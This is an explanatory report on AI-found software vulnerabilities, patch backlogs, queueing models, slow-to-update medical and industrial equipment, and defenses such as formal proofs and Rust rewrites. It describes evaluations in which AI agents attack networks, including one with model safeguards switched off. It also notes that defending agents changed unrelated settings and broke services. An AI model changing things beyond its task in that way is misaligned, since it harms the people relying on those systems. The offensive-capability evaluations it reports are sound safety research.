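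The difference between 97 and 217 doesn't mean that maintainers repaired only 120 flaws in more than five months, because the two numbers measure different things. The 97 comes from the dashboard, where Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which it knows of a released patch. The 217 comes from its ledger, the list of fingerprints, and covers only entries with the status "fixed". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two and found that the dashboard's own figure for November was 629, which includes the 217. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that the two already differed in August, with 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger.

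| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, by the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

The August figure for reports comes from the ledger, so it is less certain than the others. The November total would be a little higher if counted the way May's was, because Anthropic had since stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

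From May to November, Anthropic sent about 650 reports a month, and maintainers released about 99 patches a month. The number of reported but unpatched flaws grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At 99 patches a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them, even if no new reports arrived.

The pace of repair hardly changed, at about 103 a month until late August and 93 a month after that, while reports rose from roughly 220 a month to about 1,250. We would expect this if maintainers were already working at full capacity, although patches take time and many of the autumn's reports were only weeks old in November. The six to seven months that Epoch AI allows would have run out between early October and early November. By then maintainers had patched 12 percent of what Anthropic had reported to them.

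The backlog looks worse than it is for several reasons. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to notice the change itself. They also seem to fix the dangerous flaws first. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic classed as serious, or 14 percent, compared with 6 percent of all reports. Some unchecked reports also don't describe a real vulnerability, so they will never lead to a patch.

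The two-week average repair time from May errs in the other direction, making repairs look faster than they are. It includes only completed repairs, which tend to be the quick ones, and 455 of the 530 serious flaws were still unrepaired.

### Maintainers who asked for fewer reports

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to design patches.

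The best-documented case is curl, a data transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices. In May its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, described spending hours on five findings that Mythos Preview had presented as confirmed. Only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. By November he had received 45 more reports from Anthropic and analyzed 34. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine were still awaiting assessment. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public since 26 October because there are too many to handle confidentially.

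curl is probably not typical. Experts have searched its code for decades, so real flaws are scarce and false alarms make up more of what is left. But suppose that other maintainers rejected unchecked reports at the same rate. About 1,800 of the 3,225 would need no patch, and more than 2,600 reported flaws would still be open.

Anthropic nevertheless plans to give maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. For reports sent from January 2027, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic reasonably argues that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is less likely to stay secret for 90 days. It will make exceptions for software that is hard to update, and the deadlines do not apply to OSS Scanner's unreviewed findings.

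A disclosure deadline can make a company prioritize a flaw, but it doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to fix one. Some serious flaws have already passed the old 90-day limit, and Anthropic has given their maintainers another 30 days before it publishes the reports. If a maintainer misses that date too, attackers will be able to read about a flaw for which users have no patch. Anthropic offers help, including free use of its models for eligible maintainers, and promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

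### Doubts about the data

In an early response, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none had led to a patch. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing details.

Part of his puzzle is explained by timing, since most reports were only weeks old in early June. The lack of details is harder to excuse, but Anthropic can't easily avoid it, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. The fingerprints partly make up for the missing details. They can show that Anthropic wrote a description before a certain date, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the flaw is real until Anthropic reveals the text.

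VulnCheck has made the most persistent criticism. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of those catalogued in 2026 by early November. Attackers had used two of them. Garrity also questions the 94.2 percent confirmation rate because the ledger contains 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

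The rate is less impressive than it sounds, though Anthropic explains what it means. It covers only the candidates that the firms reviewed, about 17 percent of the total, and a flaw counts as valid even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging, because maintainers need to know which flaws are urgent. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5 percent of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way.

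VulnCheck's account of repairs is too pessimistic. It reports 15 new fixes between its September and November analyses, while the dashboard shows 208. As Cornelißen points out, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it may have an interest in a negative headline, while Anthropic has an interest in a positive one. Neither count includes repairs the partners made to their own products, which may be most of what Glasswing has achieved.

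Cornelißen's own project suggests the low repair rate is not inevitable. It reported 120 AI-assisted findings to 15 open-source projects, each with a proof that the maintainer could reproduce, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent. Each project received an average of eight reports, about the same as Anthropic's average of seven or eight, so the number of reports per maintainer does not explain the difference. Careful checking may explain part of it. But fifteen projects is a small sample, and their maintainers may have been unusually responsive.

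### Where repair has become faster

Companies that repair their own code now do so much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Users of Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch, or about a hundred a day, while the open-source maintainers patch about a hundred a month. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership, because a company's engineers can change its code without asking a volunteer or coordinating a disclosure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

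The largest public example is Microsoft, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026. Krebs on Security reported that this was more than in any earlier full year and that Microsoft credited language models for the volume. A well-staffed company can therefore greatly increase its output of patches, but it's unclear whether Microsoft is catching up, because it doesn't publish how many known flaws it has yet to fix.

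Bundling makes this kind of speed-up easier on customers. Microsoft combines many patches in one monthly update, so an office restarts its computers no more often to install a hundred fixes than to install ten. But more fixes mean more things that might break, so the office has more to test.

AI can also write patches without human help. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, the finalists' automated systems found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted and patched 61 percent. Models have improved a lot since then. But a patch in the contest only had to pass the organizers' tests, and no maintainer had to take responsibility for it for the next ten years. Only 12 percent of Anthropic's reports had led to a patch by November because too few people have the authority and time to approve patches, even when machines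 can write them.

### How many repairs are urgent

Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck figures that the French technology site Clubic reported in November. That share has stayed stable while the number of recorded vulnerabilities has more than doubled. It is lower than the historical six percent or so, perhaps partly because attackers have had less time to use recent flaws. In a Microsoft analysis, *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) also find that attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws with serious consequences.

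If defenders knew which flaws belonged to that group, the backlog would hardly matter, because they could repair one or two in a hundred and leave the rest. They can make a fair guess from how exposed a program is and what an attacker would gain. But they don't act much on such guesses, or even on better information. In the Moody's data, organizations patched the vulnerabilities that attackers were already using only 20 days sooner than the others.

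The number of exploited vulnerabilities can also grow while the percentage stays the same. VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 recorded vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. At 1.4 percent, about 1,400 of them would be exploited, up from fewer than 700. The percentage may have stayed low because writing an exploit used to take skilled work, so attackers chose their targets carefully. The operator who used a few hundred AI agents to attack print servers in August had less need to be selective about targets.

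### How a backlog grows

A basic result of queueing theory is that a waiting line grows for as long as customers arrive faster than staff can serve them. Speeding up the staff slows this growth but doesn't stop it unless they can serve customers faster than new ones arrive. The two queueing models mentioned earlier apply this to vulnerabilities and add attackers, who also take flaws out of the line by exploiting them.

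*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* assumes, in its simple example, that defenders patch at a fixed rate and that attackers succeed more often when more flaws are open. A flaw leaves the backlog when defenders patch it or attackers first exploit it. Five flaws arrive per unit of time, and defenders can patch 2.5 of them. The backlog grows until attackers are exploiting the other 2.5 per unit of time.

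The paper then assumes that AI makes arrivals, attacks and patching all four times as fast. The number of open flaws stays the same, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If defenders lack AI and patching stays at its original speed, exploits rise to 13.23. These values are somewhat too low for the stated assumptions. Without AI, five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders patch at most 2.5, so attackers must exploit at least the other 2.5. Balancing arrivals against departures gives 2.5 exploits and 100 open flaws without AI, 10 and 100 when everything speeds up, and 17.5 and 175 when only defenders lack AI. The corrected values don't change the conclusion.

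Attackers still get half of the flaws when both sides speed up equally, but they get seven out of eight when only they speed up. An equal speed-up therefore doesn't make any particular flaw more dangerous. It does make a year's worth of attacks happen in three months, which is still bad for an organization that needs time to recover from each one.

In the same model, spare capacity reduces the number of flaws that attackers exploit. If 100 flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch exactly 100, attackers still exploit about seven, because flaws arrive irregularly and a backlog forms after every burst. If defenders can patch 200, the number drops to 0.3, so a team that is idle about half the time may be the right size.

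The real repair times in the paper also vary more than the simple example assumes. The data cover 4,410 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects from 2016 to 2024, and very long delays were much more common than ordinary random variation would produce. In simulations with these data, shifting effort according to the state of the backlog cut the average number of open flaws by over 90 percent on the same budget. A company might do something similar by moving engineers between teams, but open-source projects mostly can't, because nobody can reassign a volunteer from one program to another.

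*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* adds two complications. Defenders must discover a flaw before they can queue it for patching, and attackers attract more attackers, as when word of a working exploit spreads. Each attacker leaves after using the flaw. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the defenders' discovery rate and their spare patching capacity, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear.

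In the paper's example, AI doubles the rate at which attackers join and the rates at which defenders discover and patch flaws. The rates at which new flaws appear (0.8) and attackers leave (0.25) stay the same.

| | Without AI | Both sides doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Defenders' discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 | 2.00 − 0.80 = 1.20 |
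| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | no limit |

Doubling raises spare patching capacity sixfold and the attackers' growth almost fourfold, because each is what remains after a subtraction, but it only doubles the discovery rate. Discovery was faster than the attackers' growth before AI and becomes slower with it. A few flaws that defenders are late to discover then attract so many attackers that the average number of attackers has no upper limit.

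"No limit" is not literally true, since the world has a finite number of attackers and computers to break into. The runaway growth also disappears in the paper's analysis of attackers who gradually lose interest. Still, equal improvements on both sides can leave defenders worse off.

Discovery is the slowest process in the example after the speed-up, but for open-source software in 2026 the slowest is clearly repair. The paper sets aside the case where flaws enter the patching queue faster than they leave it, because the queue then grows forever. Anthropic's 650 reports and 99 patches a month fit that case, at least for now. The paper also proves that a defender with a fixed budget does best by keeping discovery and spare patching capacity equal. By that rule, paying a maintainer would do more good than paying for another scan.

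### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

A backlog of known flaws is not in itself a new danger, because the flaws were in the software before Claude found them. If their number is finite and maintainers eventually repair them, the surge in reports will be temporary and the software will be much safer afterwards, as Anthropic expects. Speeding up attackers and defenders equally would also be fairly harmless in that case. In the first queue model, attackers would exploit half of a program's thousand flaws whether the process took four years or one. If defenders fell behind, attackers would exploit 875.

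Rediscovery, when different teams find the same flaw, is a sign that the supply of flaws is limited. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one team found 100 flaws in a program, another found 80, and 40 were on both lists, the same method would suggest a total of about 200. If there were far more flaws, the lists would overlap less. By this reasoning, the rising rate of rediscovery that worries Anthropic is also encouraging, because it means defenders are finding a substantial part of what attackers could find.

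However, the method assumes that the two searches are independent, and language models probably search in similar places. They may keep finding the same easy flaws while thousands of others remain, so the true total is likely higher than such an estimate. Most of the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are even weaker evidence, because Anthropic's own models found both copies. The 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them are stronger evidence. In one case, according to an earlier VulnCheck analysis, the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, well before Anthropic's report.

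So far, Claude has kept finding new candidates at a growing rate, from about 1,000 a month between May and August to over 5,000 a month between August and November. Anthropic was using newer models, and each improvement reveals flaws that earlier models missed. In October, Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, including protections that had silently stopped working (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*). Public totals are a poor guide to how many flaws remain because they omit flaws that someone has found but not disclosed, as Epoch AI notes in an analysis of 21 large software producers.

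Programmers also keep adding flaws, through new code, increasingly written with AI, and through faulty patches such as PHP's incomplete October fix. The number of flaws in a program falls only while its maintainers remove them faster than they add them. Maintainers of old software that hardly changes may achieve this with a few years of repairs. For software that changes every week, the best hope is to scan each change before release, or to write the program in a way that rules out whole types of flaw. A flaw that developers catch before release needs no disclosure, and users have no emergency update to install.

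## Hospitals, utilities and factories that cannot update quickly

Scanning new code before release does not protect the machines that hospitals, utilities and factories already own. Many of these machines stay in use for 15 or 20 years, and their owners may leave an available patch uninstalled for years. The URGENT/11 vulnerabilities, for example, affected both hospital pumps and industrial controllers. All eleven were in VxWorks, an operating system for computers built into other equipment, and its maker, Wind River, released patches in July 2019.

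### An infusion pump

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A hospital can't simply download Wind River's patch, because VxWorks is only one part of the pump's built-in software, or firmware. The manufacturer has to build new firmware and check that the pump still gives the right dose and sounds its alarms.

The US regulator, the FDA, usually doesn't need to review medical device updates that only improve security, so certification often doesn't delay them. But a manufacturer may combine security fixes with other changes that do need clearance. After a 2020 recall of its Alaris pumps, the manufacturer BD had to wait until July 2023 for the FDA to clear the updated version.

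The hospital then has to install the firmware. Pumps move between wards, so technicians must find each one, wait until no patient needs it, load the new version and test it. Some newer models accept updates over the hospital's wireless network, but staff still have to take them out of use. If a hospital has 2,000 pumps and each takes half an hour, two technicians who did nothing else would need about 14 weeks. If AI cut the manufacturer's programming from a month to a day, the hospital could start four weeks sooner, but installation would still take 14 weeks.

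A Palo Alto Networks scan of more than 200,000 infusion pumps, published in March 2022, found that 52 percent still had two of the URGENT/11 flaws more than 900 days after Wind River released a patch. Some of the other 48 percent never had the flaws, so fewer than half of the affected pumps had been fixed. In the Moody's data, the median for ordinary patches was 107 days.

### An industrial controller

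A programmable logic controller is a small, sturdy computer that opens valves and starts motors in a factory or waterworks. Its owner depends on the manufacturer for new firmware. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) reports that after the discovery of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption program OpenSSL, owners of ordinary web servers could update quickly, but owners of industrial control systems had to wait weeks for their suppliers to rebuild and test the firmware. Owners whose supplier had gone out of business never received a fix.

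Once the firmware exists, the plant has to schedule its installation, because the controller usually has to restart. An oil refinery may run for three to six years between full shutdowns. Some plants have paired controllers, so one can run the process while a technician updates the other. A small water utility may have no second controller, no spare to test the update on, and no staff who know the equipment well.

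Operators have good reason to be careful about updates. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. A controller that fails during an update can stop production or leave a valve in the wrong position.

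Armis, the security company that discovered URGENT/11, reported in December 2020 that 97 percent of the affected industrial devices in its data were still unpatched after 17 months. Armis and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection for such equipment, so they have an interest in alarming figures, and both counts are several years old. But the slowest steps are still physical. AI can help a manufacturer write and test firmware and help a plant plan the work, but it can't bring forward the refinery's next shutdown unless someone accepts the cost.

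### Organizations that attackers used to ignore

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge" for badly protected organizations, which patch slowly, depend on legacy systems and have too few security staff. Arguments about whether AI favors attack or defense usually assume that defenders respond to a greater threat by spending more. In an earlier model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first but eventually helps the defender, because the defender can find every flaw in a system that doesn't change. An organization that hardly invests in security never reaches the point where extra investment favors the defender.

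Many of these organizations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce. Someone had to choose the target, adapt the exploit and find a way through the network, at some risk of arrest. Murphy and Stone argue that AI weakens these limits because agents can do most of the work, people with little training can direct them, and investigators can no longer recognize culprits by their personal habits. Criminals may start attacking small hospitals if doing so takes a few dollars of computing instead of a week of a skilled attacker's time.

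The British government found that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and having a policy does not guarantee that every update is installed on time. The credit-reporting company Equifax began patching within days of a warning in March 2017 but missed one application on an old system. Attackers broke in on 13 May, stayed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told the company years earlier to keep a proper inventory of its equipment.

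Murphy and Stone acknowledge that AI could probably have found the forgotten application by reading logs and network traffic. They doubt that such help will reach most organizations in time, because each has its own mixture of old and new systems and someone has to adapt the tool to it. Hiring may not solve this either, because there won't be enough security staff if many organizations look for them after the same wave of attacks.

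Evidence for their August 2025 prediction of a surge in attacks took more than a year to appear. On 3 November 2026, experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers relied on hacking frameworks and cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). This fits the prediction well, but the NCSC relies partly on victims' reports, so some of the rise may reflect victims getting better at recognizing AI.

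The NCSC largely blames underinvestment. In *Cyber chief*, a press release from November, it warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organizations exposed, and it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### Why AI defenses arrive slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more general explanation for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use those products. The last step is slow because workers have to change their habits, organizations their procedures, and governments their rules. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, since they first had to rearrange their factories.

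People have good reason to move even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The essay describes a program from the software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly predicted what doctors suspected. A hospital with this experience will want to test an AI security system thoroughly before giving it access to the pumps.

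Attackers don't need such tests, because a criminal whose AI agent fails nine times in ten can simply try ten hospitals. A hospital can't accept a defense that breaks one pump in ten. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, also argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. Chismon cites a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political.

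Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about computer security, because developers can run AI tools on their own code and fix flaws before attackers find them. This argument applies well to software makers such as Mozilla and Microsoft, but much less to a hospital, which can't rewrite the firmware in its pumps.

Adoption figures support their view that use spreads gradually. A quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found in the third quarter that 16 percent of US employees used AI daily at work. Adoption varies even more between countries than between industries. In February, Bengio and colleagues estimated that over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

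None of these figures measures the use of AI for security. A business counts as a user if its staff write advertisements with a chatbot, so the share that uses AI to protect old equipment is probably much smaller than a quarter. But a business may have AI in its antivirus program without knowing it, and adopting AI this way takes almost no effort.

### Twenty-three contests between AI agents

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether AI is better at attack or defense when neither side has to wait for an institution. The experiment consisted of 23 contests, each 15 minutes long, on the training platform Hack The Box. In each contest, two teams received identical Linux machines with unknown flaws. Each team had one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's, and all the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

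Each contest had two teams, so there were 46 results. The percentages are shares of teams, and in the second row a team succeeded if it patched at least one flaw.

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Also kept every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% |

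Defenders did significantly better than attackers when they only had to patch a flaw, but the difference disappeared when they also had to keep their services running. More than half of the teams that patched a flaw had some interruption, often because the defending agent changed unrelated settings. Uptime scores decided ten of the eleven contests that had a winner. For a hospital, the 23.9 percent is the more relevant figure.

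With only 46 results, finding no difference doesn't prove that the two sides are equal. The data are consistent with anything from a 14-point advantage for defenders who keep services running to a 22-point advantage for attackers. Under the strictest definition of defense, attackers could be ahead by as much as 30 points.

The contests also leave out nearly everything that delays a real patch. The defending agents had the administrator's password from the start, while the attackers had only the machine's address. No supplier had to produce firmware, nobody had to approve a change, and no patient or production line depended on the machine. But the short time limit hurt attackers too, because they needed several steps to break in and then take full control. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, whose model is now well over a year old. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for Alias Robotics,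 which develops the framework they tested.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

Newer models are far better at carrying out cyberattacks. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, it had no deliberately planted way in.

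OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that helped find the PHP flaws, never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At GPT-6.2 Astra's pace, an attacker could carry out about 20 such attacks in a row in the two weeks that careful British businesses allow themselves to install an update.

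The conditions favored the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended, and nobody was defending the network. A good security team might have noticed the intrusion and cut it off within 15 hours. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the NCSC observed in March that AI attacks were still fairly easy to detect, but this was before the Astra models.

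That paper concluded in August that AI was not yet getting attackers into networks with sound basic security. The December test is strong evidence against that conclusion, although the setup error leaves some doubt about how much the models could have done from outside.

Most hospitals and small utilities are easier targets than Zero Energy. In July, AISI and its US counterpart tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on a weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, which is enough for an attacker with many targets. The strongest closed models completed it in six or seven of ten.

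### Protecting equipment that stays unpatched

Owners who can't repair old equipment can still make it harder for attackers to reach. Measures that do this take less work than updating every device, but most require someone to visit the site.

| Measure | Site visit |
|---|---|
| Isolating the equipment | usually once, to install switches or change cables |
| Filtering its traffic | once, to install the filter; new rules can come remotely |
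| AI monitoring | usually once, to install sensors, and sometimes to deal with an alarm |
| Managed security service | seldom for monitoring, often for repairs |
| Legal duty to supply updates | not for the supply, but often for the installation |

Isolation means dividing the network so that, for example, pumps can communicate only with the server that manages them. An attacker who takes over an office computer then can't reach the pumps directly. If the building has modern network switches, an administrator may be able to divide the network remotely. Complete isolation is rare, because nurses want pump data in patients' records and factory managers want production figures. It can fail when a technician connects an infected laptop or memory stick.

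A filter works much like the ones that protected websites during the PHP emergency. One of the worst URGENT/11 flaws involves a marker for urgent data that ordinary network traffic rarely uses, so a firewall can discard every message that carries it. The pump remains vulnerable, but that attack no longer reaches it. However, firewalls and similar devices also have flaws. Verizon reported in 2025 that organizations had fully patched only about 54 percent of the vulnerabilities it tracked in such devices over the year, and that the median time to patch was 32 days.

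Monitoring suits this equipment because a controller does much the same thing every day, so an unusual command stands out more than it would on an office laptop. Sensors can copy the traffic without touching the machine, so they can't break it. Someone still has to respond to alarms at any hour. An AI could disconnect the device immediately, but disconnecting a pump might also stop a nurse from seeing that it has run empty. The defending agents interrupted services in the contests, which is a reason to start with alerts and let people decide.

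Small organizations can hire an outside company to do much of this, and Murphy and Stone recommend that governments subsidize such services. But a failure at one provider can affect all its customers. In 2021, criminals reached up to 1,500 businesses by exploiting a Kaseya program that many IT providers used. A managed service also can't replace old controllers or cryptographic hardware remotely.

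Lawmakers have started by regulating suppliers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of most connected products to fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027 and don't cover products already on the market by then. The Act also excludes medical devices, which have separate rules. In the United States, since 2023, manufacturers seeking approval for new connected medical devices have had to show the FDA a plan for security updates.

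Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, objects that the EU Act checks a product once, even though AI may find a serious flaw in it a week later. He cites data on 3,549 vulnerabilities with known exploits, in which the median time to an exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. If the years refer to disclosure, the true fall may be smaller, because a flaw disclosed in 2025 that takes 771 days to exploit can't be in the data yet.

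He proposes that AI agents continuously check and defend products. In his tests on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower, an AI defender contained attacks that completely took over the unprotected machines. His employer, Alias Robotics, develops such agents. A lawn mower can stop working without much harm. For a pump, a regulator would have to decide how much the software may change itself after certification.

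Even when updates arrive continuously, the hospital or factory still has to install them. Support may also end long before the equipment wears out. If a factory buys a controller in 2028 with five years of support and uses it for 20 years, it will run it for 15 years with no guarantee of new patches.

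## Software proved correct or rewritten to remove whole classes of flaw

A hospital that needs 14 weeks to update its infusion pumps would gain a lot from pumps that seldom need a security update. Developers can make such updates rarer by proving mathematically that a program lacks certain flaws, or by rewriting it in a programming language that doesn't allow them. Both methods are decades old, but they used to cost too much for most software.

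### Buterin's case for the defender

In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin expects the "endgame" of computer security to favor defenders strongly, because developers can search their code for flaws before anyone else sees it. An attacker who alone had a superhuman flaw-finder would find many flaws, but once developers have such tools too, they can run them on every change and find all the flaws before release. Many people, including security professionals, think instead that attackers will always find another flaw and that defenders can only patch quickly.

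Buterin makes two exceptions. Some flaws exist because human intentions are complicated, which makes it hard to state exactly what the program should do. And where security matters little, companies will use better tools to write code more cheaply or write more of it, instead of making it safer. He thinks neither exception applies when the question is whether an attacker can take over "the thing keeping us alive".

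His argument also holds only if the tools are openly available. Project Glasswing did not meet that condition at first, because Anthropic gave its strongest model only to selected partners. A developer whose model is weaker than the attacker's will miss flaws that the attacker finds, just as older Claude models missed flaws that newer ones found. A developer who relies on searching therefore never knows when the search is complete. A proof can rule out the flaws it covers, because even a much better model can't find a counterexample to a true theorem.

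Buterin's own evidence was weak. He extrapolated a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code from a survey by an AI research tool, and he admitted he was more optimistic than most experts. In May 2026 he based his case mainly on formal verification. According to Bankless, he now expects AI-assisted proofs to become one of the most important tools in computer security.

### How a proof works

Suppose a program adds up the numbers in a list of n items. Programmers count positions from 0, so the last item is at position n − 1. The program starts with i = 0. As long as i < n, it reads the number at position i, adds it to the total and increases i by one. It must never read outside the list.

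1. Someone writes the specification in a formal language: whenever the program reads position i, 0 ≤ i < n.
2. A person or an AI produces the proof. Since i starts at 0 and only increases, it is never negative. The program checks that i < n just before each read, so i is never too large.
3. A small program, the checker, confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic and the text of the program. If a step doesn't follow, the checker rejects the proof.

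If the programmer types ≤ instead of <, the program also reads position 3 of a three-item list, which is just past the end. The proof fails because i ≤ n allows i = n. An ordinary test could miss the mistake, since the memory after the list might contain a zero and leave the total correct. In Heartbleed, a similar error, OpenSSL didn't check a length supplied by the attacker and sent back memory beyond the real data.

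The proof covers lists of every length, not just the ones somebody tested. It can also come from an unreliable source, provided the checker is reliable. This suits language models, which produce a lot of text quickly but make mistakes.

The second step used to take the most work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel (the central program that controls a computer and keeps other programs apart), which has 8,700 lines of C and around 165,000 lines of proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to the effort of writing such proofs by hand than to any gap in the theory. It also finds that general coding agents now do better than specialized proof systems.

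### Rewriting C in Rust

The programming language C lets a program read and write memory outside its own data. Roughly 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows involve such errors in C or the related language C++, according to *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026).

Rust, a newer language, prevents these memory errors. Its compiler, which turns source code into a working program, tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use memory after giving it up. The finished program also checks, as it runs, that any list position it uses is within the list. With the mistaken ≤, a Rust program would stop with an error instead of reading past the end. Stopping can still do harm. Wallach mentions a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 that began when Rust code stopped because an expected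 value was missing.

Rust also has a keyword, "unsafe", that marks passages where the programmer, rather than the compiler, is responsible for safety. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* points out that Rust's safety guarantee holds only if neither the program nor anything it depends on uses the keyword.

Google reduced memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages and replacing some sensitive parts, while leaving most of the old code in place. By Google's count, these vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Other security measures may have contributed to the decline, which took five years and happened mostly without help from AI.

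Rewriting old code by hand is much more expensive. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. He manages TRACTOR, a DARPA programme that began in June 2025 with six teams. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, the programme aims to translate old C code automatically into Rust as good as a skilled developer would write, which would eliminate memory-safety flaws as a class.

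*Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) describes how an AI agent can rewrite C programs in Rust. The agent reads the whole C project, writes a Rust version and corrects it until it compiles. It then writes tests that give both versions the same inputs, compares the outputs and repairs the differences. The C version always counts as right, even where it has a bug, because other programs may depend on the bug. A translated library must also offer the same functions under the same names, so that it can replace the original without changes to the programs that use it.

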